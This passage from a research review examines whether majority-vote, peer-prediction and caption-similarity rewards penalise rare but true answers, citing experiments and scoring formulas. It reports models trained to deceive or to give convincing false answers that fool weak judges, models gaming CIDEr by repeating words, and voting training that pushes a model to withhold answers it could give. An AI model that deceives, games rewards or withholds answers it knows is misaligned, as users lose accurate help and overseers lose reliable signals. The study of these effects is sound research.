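where *misdirection* is the part of the update at right angles to the gold direction. Take ε = 0.3 and ρ₉ = 0.022, and suppose that the errors are unrelated, so that ρₑ = 0. The misdirection is then 0.21 times the gold update with 256 questions and 0.07 times with 2,560. If ρₑ is also 0.022, it falls only from 0.35 to 0.31, and no batch size brings it below 0.3. A mistake that pushes in the same direction on many questions is a *shared error*, and more data does not average it out.

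The main model made many mistakes, but the errors that voting introduced had almost no common direction. The average cosine between gradients was at most 0.0004 for these errors, about the same as for a random reward, compared with 0.022 for gold gradients on questions where the majority was right.

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by corrupting a gold reward. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

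| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Simple arithmetic explains the middle column. With 30 percent of rewards flipped at random, a correct answer gets a 1 with probability 0.7 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. The average gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but correct answers still get a higher average reward on every question. The length rule rewards the same error on every question, and at 30 percent the update moves the model slightly away from the truth.

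This contrast matters for fact D, the advice about morning light. An F1 reward lowers an otherwise complete answer's score whenever the answer adds a true fact that the reference lacks. The facts differ across thousands of unrelated questions, but the pressure to say less is the same. Cancellation therefore protects a model against scattered errors in an answer key, but not against a scoring rule that marks down every addition. Raters who prefer familiar text would also produce a shared error. Wilson and colleagues tested one reward model on mathematics answers and found a small but measurable deviation, with a corrected cosine of 0.982.

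If a question's own answers contribute less than 1 percent of the change on that question, one reference that doesn't mention morning light will also have little effect on the model's advice about sleep. The omission matters more if many references leave out similar facts.

### What voting did over a training run

Two training runs can still produce different results even when their single updates agree. Wilson and colleagues tracked the main model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, sampling 64 answers to each. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20 percent. Chance differences between samples would change about 7 percent. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that had been right became wrong.

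The training data contained one of these 134 problems and close variants of two others, and excluding them made little difference. The corrections therefore came almost entirely from practice on other problems. They are the study's best evidence that voting can do more than entrench a model's existing answers, because correct answers that had been in the minority became the most common ones.

The gold reward still did better. After 20 steps, it had raised the accuracy of single answers on all of MATH-500 by 26.2 points, compared with 23.7 for voting. The difference was larger for the majority of 64 answers, whose accuracy rose from 74.7 percent to 84.5 with the gold reward but only to 77.2 with voting. So voting mostly made the model give its majority answer more consistently, and it corrected far fewer wrong majorities than the gold reward. Doubling the number of questions per step did not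 close the gap. The errors from voting also pointed slightly in the same direction from one step to the next, with an average cosine of 0.03, so they built up a little faster than a random walk.

Wilson and colleagues list further limits. They trained only one model, from a family known to improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The runs lasted 26 steps, and the model's answers became sharply more varied after step 15 of the voting run, a phase they did not analyze. They also expect voting to fail where many questions invite the same misconception, or where training returns to the same questions until errors accumulate. They did not test either prediction, but other experiments come close.

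### When the wrong answer wins

Kaya and colleagues prove that voting does suppress a correct minority answer if a model trains on one question in isolation. They assume the ideal optimum with a drift penalty, under which

new probability of the correct answer = old probability / (1 + P × (exp(1/β) − 1))

where P is the starting probability of the wrong majority answer. Take the earlier sum, to which 40 of 64 answers were 12 and 24 were 14, the right result. The correct answer starts at 37.5 percent. It falls to 18 percent with β = 1, and to about 0.003 percent with β = 0.1.

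If the wrong answer starts with a probability of at least 75 percent and the model samples 32 answers per round, the wrong answer has at least a 98 percent chance of remaining the most probable answer through ten rounds of the same training. This proof applies to training on a single question. Kaya and colleagues say it does not cover training on many questions together, where what the model learns from one question can carry over to others, so the result is compatible with the 13 corrected majorities.

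A large batch doesn't help either if the same wrong answer wins on most questions. Kaya and colleagues used voting to train BAGEL-7B, a model that reads and generates images, on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. The model tended to answer "unanswerable" even when the photograph contained the answer, and this reply won the vote in 99.2 percent of training steps. Most steps didn't change the model because all the answers got the same reward. Of the few that did, 79.3 percent made "unanswerable" more likely. This is a shared error in the sense of Wilson and colleagues, and it pushes a model to withhold answers it could give.

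Voting also gave poor supervision where the model most needed it. For each question, Kaya and colleagues took one answer that each training method would have rewarded and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether it was correct. For the methods that relied on the model's own votes or judgments, the rewarded answer was wrong 22 to 79 percentage points more often on questions the model had initially got wrong. Their own method avoids this by having the model write a new question and its answer first, then create an image to fit them. It corrected 14.4 percent of the questions on which an initial vote was wrong, compared with 9.3 percent for the best rival method.

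Shen and colleagues measured how often models sampled the right answer but the majority chose a different one. In the trained models they inspected, more questions had at least one correct answer among 32 samples than had a correct majority answer. The gap was especially wide for a small Qwen model on AMC23, another set of competition problems.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues trained a second model to recognize wrong majorities and correct minorities, using separate problems with known answers. During training, this checker judged the leading answer and, if it rejected that one, the runner-up. Single-answer accuracy improved in all nine combinations of model, problem set and checker they tried, in one case from 56.1 to 59.4 percent. The largest differences were in whether a model produced any correct answer over repeated attempts. After training on votes, a Llama model produced at least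 one correct answer in 32 attempts on 67.0 percent of its MATH-500 questions, compared with 85.9 percent with the checker and 91.6 percent with a gold reward. The models had trained on these same questions, so the gold figure partly reflects exposure to the answers. The checker had no access to those answers, which makes its advantage over plain voting more meaningful.

Longer training can end in complete collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority-vote rewards on several models and found improvement only in those with extra training in mathematics. On science questions, a general model with 3 billion parameters improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it moved towards giving a single output. A model that always gives the same output earns a full reward on every question, so every advantage is zero and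 the reward can't move the model away from that output. The runs by Wilson and colleagues were far too short to rule out this outcome.

Rahman and colleagues also replaced some correct labels with each model's own most common wrong answer, to imitate a wrong majority. With up to 30 percent of the labels replaced, most models did about as well as with clean ones, in line with the cancellation argument. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even with 70 percent replaced, but Llama models got worse at 50 percent and above. A model's earlier training thus affects how much label error it tolerates. A Llama base model began to improve under majority-vote rewards too after Rahman and colleagues trained it on extra mathematics text and worked examples of reasoning.

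### From mathematics to facts

Most of the favorable evidence comes from mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible and different models have few reasons to arrive at the same one. Factual questions, by contrast, often have one tempting wrong answer. Liu counted how often four models from different developers all agreed, and how often their shared answer was right.

| Question set | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
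|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 85.0% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 53.4% | 7.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 48.0% | 29.8% |

Liu's description of shared errors in competition mathematics as near zero overstates the divide. Unanimous mistakes occurred on 4.0 percent of all OlympiadBench questions, slightly more than the 3.0 percent on GPQA. The GPQA figure rests on only six cases, and Liu found that in two of them the models were right and the automatic grader had misread the format. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so wrong answers coincide more easily there.

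The remaining four cases show how a conventional answer can outvote an unusual one. In one, all four models linked an absorption line in space to the best-known spectral line of hydrogen, while the answer key had the cold gas between the stars. A fifth model that gave the key's answer would have lost four to one. In another, the models gave a chemical energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram, so it is debatable whether the models were wrong.

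Learning also transfers more easily between questions in mathematics. Practice at algebra on one problem improves the chance of solving the next, which is how 13 wrong majorities could become right without any training on those problems. Learning bird names helps little in judging whether morning light improves sleep. Training on many factual questions may still encourage useful general habits, such as checking a claim before stating it, but it can't easily supply the particular fact that a majority gets wrong. Wilson and colleagues measured none of this outside mathematics. Results on science questions are mixed. A mathematics model lost 1.4 points on GPQA when Zuo and colleagues trained it on its own votes on GPQA questions, while Liu's 7-billion-parameter model gained about 3 points on GPQA after training on agreed solutions to mathematics problems.

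The reward in these experiments also depends only on a final answer, whereas advice about sleep contains several claims that can all be true at once. Suppose 3 of 64 answers mention morning light and 3 others mention a made-up herbal remedy. A vote on each claim would reject both. If most such rare claims are made up, rejecting them makes the advice more accurate on average, but the vote doesn't reward the model for keeping the true one.

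## The view that agreement can be scored without favouring the majority

In one experiment, most people said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, though the capital is Harrisburg. A reward for matching the majority would teach a model to make the same mistake. But the researchers also asked people to predict how many others would say yes. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, the group predicted more yes votes than it cast.

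The third view is that a scoring rule can use gaps like this one to reward a correct answer that few people give. Its supporters accept that counting votes favors common knowledge, but they blame the counting rather than the use of other people's answers. They avoid Waggoner and Chen's impossibility theorem by assuming more about what people know and believe about one another.

### Surprisingly popular answers

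In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. They call it the *surprisingly popular* answer.

Their explanation compares two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital, but perhaps 60 percent of people think it is. In the imaginary one, it is the capital, and 90 percent say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60 and 90 percent. The actual figure is 60, so yes gets fewer votes than predicted and no gets more. Asking more people would not correct the vote, because the majority says yes in both worlds.

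Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't help either, because people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence levels alone can't settle which answer is right, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their example adds a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. On both questions, two thirds of people say yes and are 67 percent sure, and the rest say no and are 83 percent sure. Only the predictions distinguish the two cases.

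| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes, from what everybody knows | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

Someone who says yes to the Philadelphia question is two thirds sure, and so predicts that about 86 percent of voters will say yes (2/3 × 95 + 1/3 × 67). Someone who says no predicts about 71 percent. The average prediction across all voters is 81 percent, well above the actual 67.

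The researchers tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of modern artworks. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3 percent less often than the majority answer. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on trivia. People predicted a roughly even split on 81 percent of the trivia questions, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority answer.

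The art study is the most relevant to the worry about safe, conventional answers. Few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so a person who doesn't recognize a piece is usually right to guess low. When everyone reasons this way, the vote counts the same background knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30 percent chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule classed a work as expensive when only about 25 percent of the professionals did, which removed the bias.

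In its simple form, the rule works only for questions with two possible answers. With more than two, several answers can be more common than predicted, and finding the right one requires knowing which respondents made which predictions. In a free list of sleep tips, for example, both morning light and a made-up herbal remedy could be more common than people predicted. The rule also depends on the respondents' evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false.

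### The Bayesian truth serum

Choosing a winning answer is not yet a way of paying the people who gave it. Prelec had proposed one in 2004, called the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain and test. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what percentage of people will choose each option. An answer then earns

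score = log (actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's estimates.

Suppose 30 percent of people give one answer and 70 percent give another, but the group had predicted 15 and 85 percent. With natural logarithms, the less common answer scores log(0.30/0.15) = +0.69 and the more common one scores log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. A majority-vote reward would give the less common answer 0 and the more common one 1.

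Respondents also earn a score for their predictions. Without it, they would have no reason to predict carefully, and anyone could help a favorite answer by predicting very few votes for it. The prediction score is the average of the logarithms of the predicted shares, weighted by the actual vote shares. In the example, predicting 85 and 15 percent earns 0.7 × log 0.85 + 0.3 × log 0.15 = −0.68. Predicting the true shares, 70 and 30 percent, earns −0.61, the highest possible score.

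It is less obvious why honest answers should score well. Weaver and Prelec imagine a survey asking whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated tend to think it more common than others do. Suppose one of them puts the figure at 60 percent and expects those who have never exaggerated to put it at 40. This person then expects the average prediction to be about 52 percent, below the 60 percent they expect to answer yes, so they expect an honest yes to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, someone who has never exaggerated expects an honest no to be more common than predicted. The argument holds even for people who know they are in the minority, because the score depends on the gap between votes and predictions.

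The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and updates by the rules of probability. It also assumes a large sample in which everyone else is honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, so they tested whether the score works anyway.

In the first experiment, 133 people read a list of names and terms and marked the ones they recognized. A third of the items were invented. In one group, the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each, while in a control group a random third did. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. The truth-serum group claimed to recognize fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones.

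The researchers had told these participants that honesty would raise their scores. In another experiment they explained nothing, and people still claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This setup is closer to how a model learns from rewards. But everyone knows whether a name looks familiar, so the experiments tested whether people would be honest about themselves, not whether experts would volunteer rare knowledge about the world.

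### Language models that predict one another

A language model can assign a probability to any text, so a developer doesn't have to ask it for predictions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses these probabilities in a training reward adapted from a scheme in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). Economists call such schemes *peer prediction* because they reward a report according to what it reveals about other people's reports.

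Each round involves three roles. The *source* is the model under evaluation, and the *target* is another model that has answered the same question. The *expert*, which may be much weaker than either, estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, once without the source's answer and once with it. The source earns

score = log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

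In a legal example, the source's answer lowers the expert's log probability for the target's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the source scores −16.4. Each participant acts as the source once with each other participant as the target, and its total is the sum of those scores.

This differs from rewarding a match. The earlier partner typed "bird" for 80 percent of woodcocks and "woodcock" for the rest, so "bird" was more likely to match. Suppose the partner labels sparrows in the same way, and an expert who hears only "bird" thinks a woodcock and a sparrow equally likely. The expert then gives a 10 percent chance that the partner typed "woodcock", compared with 20 percent after hearing "woodcock". The chance of "bird" is 80 percent either way. When the picture shows a woodcock, the specific answer therefore earns on average 0.2 × log(0.20/0.10), or about 0.14, more than the generic one, even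 though the partner usually types "bird".

If everyone is honest, a source's average score equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer or making it vaguer cannot increase mutual information. Qiu and colleagues use this fact to prove two theorems.

One theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward. The other theorem allows priors to differ within limits, as long as the participants and experts are drawn at random from the same population. If there are enough of both, the reward for honest answering is very likely to be within a small margin of the reward for the best possible strategy.

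In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The questions came from a pool of 37,079 in subjects from mathematics to law, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. The only expert had 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained.

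The undamaged model answered 50.8 percent of the questions correctly. The table shows how much of that accuracy the training restored after deceptive training of different lengths.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deception | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

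They also built training pairs from the scores of a model that judged each answer directly. Training on these pairs recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Neither theorem strictly covers this experiment. A single expert is not a large random sample, and this one is unlikely to share a prior with a model sixty times its size. The experiment also restored answers the model could give before it learned to deceive. The same training made little difference to a model that hadn't been taught to deceive. So the result is good evidence that peer prediction can undo trained dishonesty, but it doesn't show that the reward draws out rare knowledge.

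### When a weak expert is better

Direct judging works badly when the participants are much stronger than the judge. Qiu and colleagues told some models to give false but convincing answers, then checked how well each scoring method identified them. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, and still worked with a difference of more than 100 times. They argue that a weak expert relies on the source because it can't work out most of the answer alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than a strong expert's.

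The advantage disappears with larger experts. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two larger experts, correct answers tended to get slightly lower peer-prediction scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the direct checking the method was meant to replace.

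Results also vary by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to protect unusual facts.

The scoring can still favour the majority. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A smaller expert, with 0.36 billion parameters, was more robust. A participant that switched alone from honesty to deception lost points on average, whatever the others were doing.

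The choice of target also matters. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer in turn, with the last model reading the other answers before writing its own. They scored each earlier answer by how well it predicted this final, pooled answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. The stated aim is to bring the models closer to the pooled answer, which makes consensus the target again. But the published algorithm trains each earlier model on its own answer, giving the most weight to answers that predicted the pooled one worst, so it is unclear whether moving towards the pooled answer caused the gains.

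### Truths that other answers don't reflect

Even with a perfect expert, peer prediction can have stable outcomes other than honesty. If all the other participants give the same stock answer to every question, the expert can already predict it, so no source can improve the prediction. Every score is then zero, and no participant gains by being the first to say something informative. Like majority voting, peer prediction can't get models out of this collapse.

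Schoenebeck and Yu mention an online experiment with an older scheme in which players coordinated on uninformative reports because these paid more than truthful ones. Under Schoenebeck and Yu's own scheme, honest reporting earns the highest reward, matched only by consistent relabelings, such as everyone saying yes for no and no for yes.

Rare knowledge is a harder problem. Suppose Ann's partner is Ben, who types "bird" for every bird. Hearing "woodcock" from Ann helps an expert predict Ben's answer no better than hearing "bird" does, so the two answers earn the same. Schoenebeck and Yu rule out such cases by assuming that any two different observations would, in at least one situation, lead to different predictions about someone else's report.

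In slides about their work, Qiu and colleagues concede that a model has no incentive to report something if it knows that nobody else has any related information. They suggest using a large and diverse group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with such information, but they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

They also argue that a better-informed source can often predict other people's mistakes. One slide has a problem about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, but it is tempting to say 3, because that is the ratio of the radii and it is easy to miss the extra turn that comes from following the curve. The problem appeared in 1982 in the SAT, an American college entrance test, and the test's answer was wrong. Someone who has worked out that the answer is 4 can guess that most people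 will say 3, while someone who says 3 has little reason to expect others to say 4.

This covers truths that correct a common mistake, such as the fact that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg, not Philadelphia. Even then, the score depends on what the source writes, not on everything it could have predicted. A bare "4" gives a weak expert little reason to expect a "3" from the target, unless the expert already knows that 3 is a common mistake. An answer that explains why people say 3 would be more useful. Qiu and colleagues score whole answers, typically 300 to 1,000 words including the reasoning, so a model could earn points for such an explanation.

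Fact D, the advice about morning light, doesn't correct anyone's mistake, and knowing it doesn't help anyone guess what other people will say about bedtimes or caffeine. If no other answer mentions light, the fact barely changes the expert's predictions. It then earns about nothing, as it did under recall, but isn't penalized as it was under F1. If a few other participants do mention light, it can earn a little, just as "woodcock" did with a partner who typed it 20 percent of the time. An unusual truth can therefore earn a reward without majority support, but at least one other participant's answer has to reflect it.

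## Do text-similarity rewards mark down true details?

Image captioning is a good test of whether rewarding agreement discourages true details, because anyone can check the photograph for a detail that none of the human captions mention, such as a blue sign. Researchers have trained captioning models on similarity to human captions since at least 2016, and have tried several alternatives on the same photographs.

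### How CIDEr scores a caption

The usual reward is CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation). Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) proposed it to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe a picture. They distinguished this from how much people like a caption, because people often prefer a description that isn't the most typical.

CIDEr splits each caption into n-grams, which are sequences of one to four words, and gives every n-gram a weight:

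weight = frequency in the caption × log (number of images / number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

The word "a" occurs in the references for nearly every image, so its weight is close to zero. "Woodcock" occurs in very few, so its weight is high. Together, the weights form a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per n-gram. CIDEr compares the caption's vector c with a reference's vector r by their cosine:

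similarity = (c · r) / (|c| × |r|)

The numerator multiplies each shared n-gram's two weights and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the texts share no n-grams. CIDEr averages this score over all the references for the image and over the four n-gram lengths.

Most training runs use a variant called CIDEr-D, which papers usually report on a scale where 1,000 means a perfect match with every reference. The best models below score around 130, so even their captions overlap only modestly with what people wrote.

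### Why rare words often don't pay

Models trained on CIDEr tend to write generic captions, even though CIDEr gives rare words more weight and so should encourage distinctive details. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) raise this puzzle in *Compare and Reweight*. The denominator in CIDEr's formula explains part of it.

Suppose a reference has two terms of weight 1 and the caption has the same two, which gives a similarity of 1. Now add a term of weight w that the reference lacks. The top of the fraction stays the same, but the caption's vector gets longer:

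similarity = 2 / (√2 × √(2 + w²)) = 1 / √(1 + w²/2)

An unmatched common word with a weight of 0.2 lowers the similarity to 0.99, while an unmatched rare word with a weight of 2 lowers it to 0.58. A true rare detail therefore reduces the similarity most when no reference mentions it, and a false detail of the same rarity reduces it by the same amount.

Including the detail can raise the score if enough references mention it. Suppose there are five references, identical except that some contain the rare word. If one does, adding the word to the caption lowers the average similarity from 0.92 to 0.66. If three do, adding it raises the average from 0.75 to 0.83. In this example, the word raises the average only when more than half the references contain it. A rarer word has more weight, which makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change this threshold.

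Real captions match their references less well, which lowers the threshold. If the caption otherwise matches only half of each reference, a detail raises the similarity when two of the five references mention it. But a detail that no reference mentions always lowers the similarity. Since the model can't see the references when it writes, adding a detail is the same gamble as typing "woodcock" in the ESP game.

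CIDEr-D complicates this by also lowering the score when the caption and the reference differ in length. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) used it to train models on Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which average 38 words and come with only one reference per image. The models learned to reach the expected length by repeating words. One caption had "aerial" three times in a row and used "houses" repeatedly. New details would also have added length, but they are less likely to match the reference than safe words used repeatedly. A revised score that tolerated shorter captions and penalized repetition largely avoided the problem.

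### What training on CIDEr did to captions

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) made CIDEr a popular reward. The model writes two captions for each photograph, one by taking the most probable word at every step and one by sampling. Training makes the sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the other, and less likely if it scores lower. The method raised the best CIDEr score on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with five human captions each, from 104.9 to 114.7.

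*Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such captions still identify their pictures. People saw a caption with two similar photographs and chose the photograph it described. Five people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The researchers also trained models on CIDEr plus a second reward, which was higher when a separate image-search model matched the caption to its own photograph more strongly than to others.

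| Source of the captions | CIDEr | Pairs that at least four of five people got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to imitate human captions | 122.0 | 59.1% |
| The same model, then trained on CIDEr | 126.0 | 56.0% |
| CIDEr plus the second reward, weight 1 | 127.7 | 61.7% |
| CIDEr plus the second reward, weight 10 | 114.3 | 64.6% |
| People | – | 82.4% |

Random guessing would give about 19 percent. The drop from 59.1 to 56.0 percent is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance. A simpler model in the same study showed no drop on a smaller set of pairs. The gap between either model and the human captions is far larger, so most of the detail was already missing before CIDEr training began.

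Luo and colleagues scored how well the captions matched the colors, sizes, objects and numbers in the references. Training on CIDEr lowered the color score from 11.8 to 7.2 and the size score from 3.7 to 2.4, but raised the object score from 36.4 to 38.4 and the number score from 3.0 to 8.9. This fits the break-even point if most annotators name the main object but only one or two mention its color. In that case, the reward discourages even some details that a reference contains.

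Wang and colleagues compared four captioning models before and after training on CIDEr. In all four, the captions became more similar to the human captions of other, similar images. For three of the models, an image-search model using the captions found the right photograph on its first attempt less often after training. In one case, the rate fell from 15.4 to 11.4 percent. The rate rose from 21.5 to 23.4 percent for the fourth, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), so training on CIDEr does not always make captions less distinctive.

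Wang and colleagues speculate that the puzzle arises because training gets stuck. They think that, because every human caption counts equally, the model learns the common words that match all of them and never reaches the rarer words that would score higher. Their next experiment supports this explanation. They gave more weight to the human captions that least resembled the captions of similar images. The transformer's captions became more distinctive, and its ordinary CIDEr score also rose, from 125.1 to 128.1. People who used the captions to choose between two photographs were right 79.6 percent of the time, up from 75.2 percent.

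Luo and colleagues' second reward also raised CIDEr when its weight was small. Models trained only on CIDEr therefore wrote more generic captions than the reward required, and better training could recover some detail without reducing agreement. At a weight of 10, however, captions identified their pictures best but CIDEr fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Reweighting can also only use details that at least one annotator wrote down.

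### Checking against the picture

Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Reference-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Contrastive Rewards*, gave a model a photograph to describe and several similar ones. The model wrote one caption with the similar photographs visible and another with some of them hidden, and training encouraged the first to score higher than the second. But the scores came from BLEU and CIDEr, so a detail could still raise the score only if it appeared in a reference caption. CIDEr rose only from 132.0 to 132.4, and a version of CIDEr that favors distinctive words rose only from 102.2 to 102.4.

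Another approach keeps the references but also checks whether the caption follows logically from them. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, found that CIDEr can give high scores to false captions. For a video of a man and a woman swimming in a pool, a caption describing a man and a whale scored 192.5, far above their starting model's average of about 45 on one of the two datasets. They subtracted a large penalty from the reward unless a second model judged that the caption followed from at least one reference. When people compared the resulting captions with those from plain CIDEr training, they judged the new captions more relevant in 18.4 percent of comparisons and the CIDEr captions more relevant in 11.6 percent, and saw no difference in the rest.

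This correction makes things worse for true details that the reference omits. The penalty applies when the second model classifies a caption as neutral, meaning that the reference neither supports nor contradicts it, as well as when it finds a contradiction. "A man and a woman are swimming in a pool" doesn't imply that the pool has blue tiles, so a caption that correctly mentions the tiles can lose as many points as one that adds the whale.

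*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) drops the references from the reward and instead uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts from the web, to score how well a caption fits the photograph. One version adds a reward for good grammar. The last column below gives the share of captions from which another CLIP model found the right photograph at the first attempt.

| Reward | CIDEr | Right photograph found first |
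|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human captions) | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CIDEr and CLIP | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% |
| CLIP alone | 11.2 | 42.5% |

For a photograph of cyclists, the model trained on CIDEr wrote that a group of people were riding bikes down a city street. When the reward was CLIP and grammar, which doesn't require a detail to appear in the reference captions, the model added "a blue sign". None of the five references mentions the sign, so this is the clearest example in the captioning experiments of a true detail missing from the references.

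The search results exaggerate the benefit, because a CLIP model both supplies the reward and scores the captions. Captions from the model trained on the CLIP reward alone led to the right photograph more often than human captions, which did so 29.5 percent of the time, yet they trailed off into strings such as "motion position area". Human judgments are better evidence. People preferred captions from the model trained on CLIP and grammar rewards to those from the model trained on CIDEr in 51.0 percent of comparisons, and preferred the CIDEr captions in 30.8 percent. The CLIP captions also contained more of the words that five new annotators used when asked specifically about backgrounds, objects and relations. For backgrounds, the share rose from 13.1 to 21.8 percent. None of these measures counts invented details, so they don't show how many false details came with the true ones.

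### Facts in the source but not in the reference

A computer can check a sentence against a table of facts more easily than against a photograph. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) studied the task of turning a table of facts about a person into a sentence, with sentences from Wikipedia as references. Their example is Michael Dahlquist, who is described in the reference as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The table doesn't name the band, but it lists his birthplace as Seattle, Washington.

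| Description after the name and dates | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" (false) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "was a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives the false sentence the highest score because its wording is closest to the reference. PARENT, proposed by Dhingra and colleagues, also uses the table. For precision, an n-gram gets full credit if it is in the reference. Otherwise it gets partial or full credit, depending on how likely the table is to support it. The simplest version estimates this from the share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table. If the advice about sleep came with a table that listed morning light, fact D would count as correct and precision would be 4/4 instead of 3/4. For recall, PARENT ignores parts of the reference that the table doesn't support and gives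 extra credit for covering more of the table.

The researchers compared these scores with 8,800 human choices between pairs of sentences. Across 13 variants of one system, PARENT's correlation with the human rankings was 0.76, BLEU's was 0.41 and CIDEr's was −0.52. A developer who used CIDEr to choose among these variants would have tended to pick worse ones. BLEU did worst on the references that contained only facts from the table. Those references left out much of the table, and BLEU marked down systems that included more, while the human judges did not. This is direct evidence that a similarity score can penalize true facts that people accept.

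PARENT is less suited to scoring single answers, which is what a training reward has to do. When comparing two sentences, it matched people's preference only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for BLEU and 50 percent for guessing. It also gives credit for details missing from the reference only if they are in the table. A sentence that correctly named the band Silkworm would get no credit for it if the reference and the table both left the band out.

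### Facts outside the source

Machine-written summaries of news articles can add true details that aren't in the source. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked the names, places, dates and numbers in 800 machine-written summaries of BBC articles. Of 2,838 such items, 862 introduced information that readers could not infer from the article. In one summary, the model correctly expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

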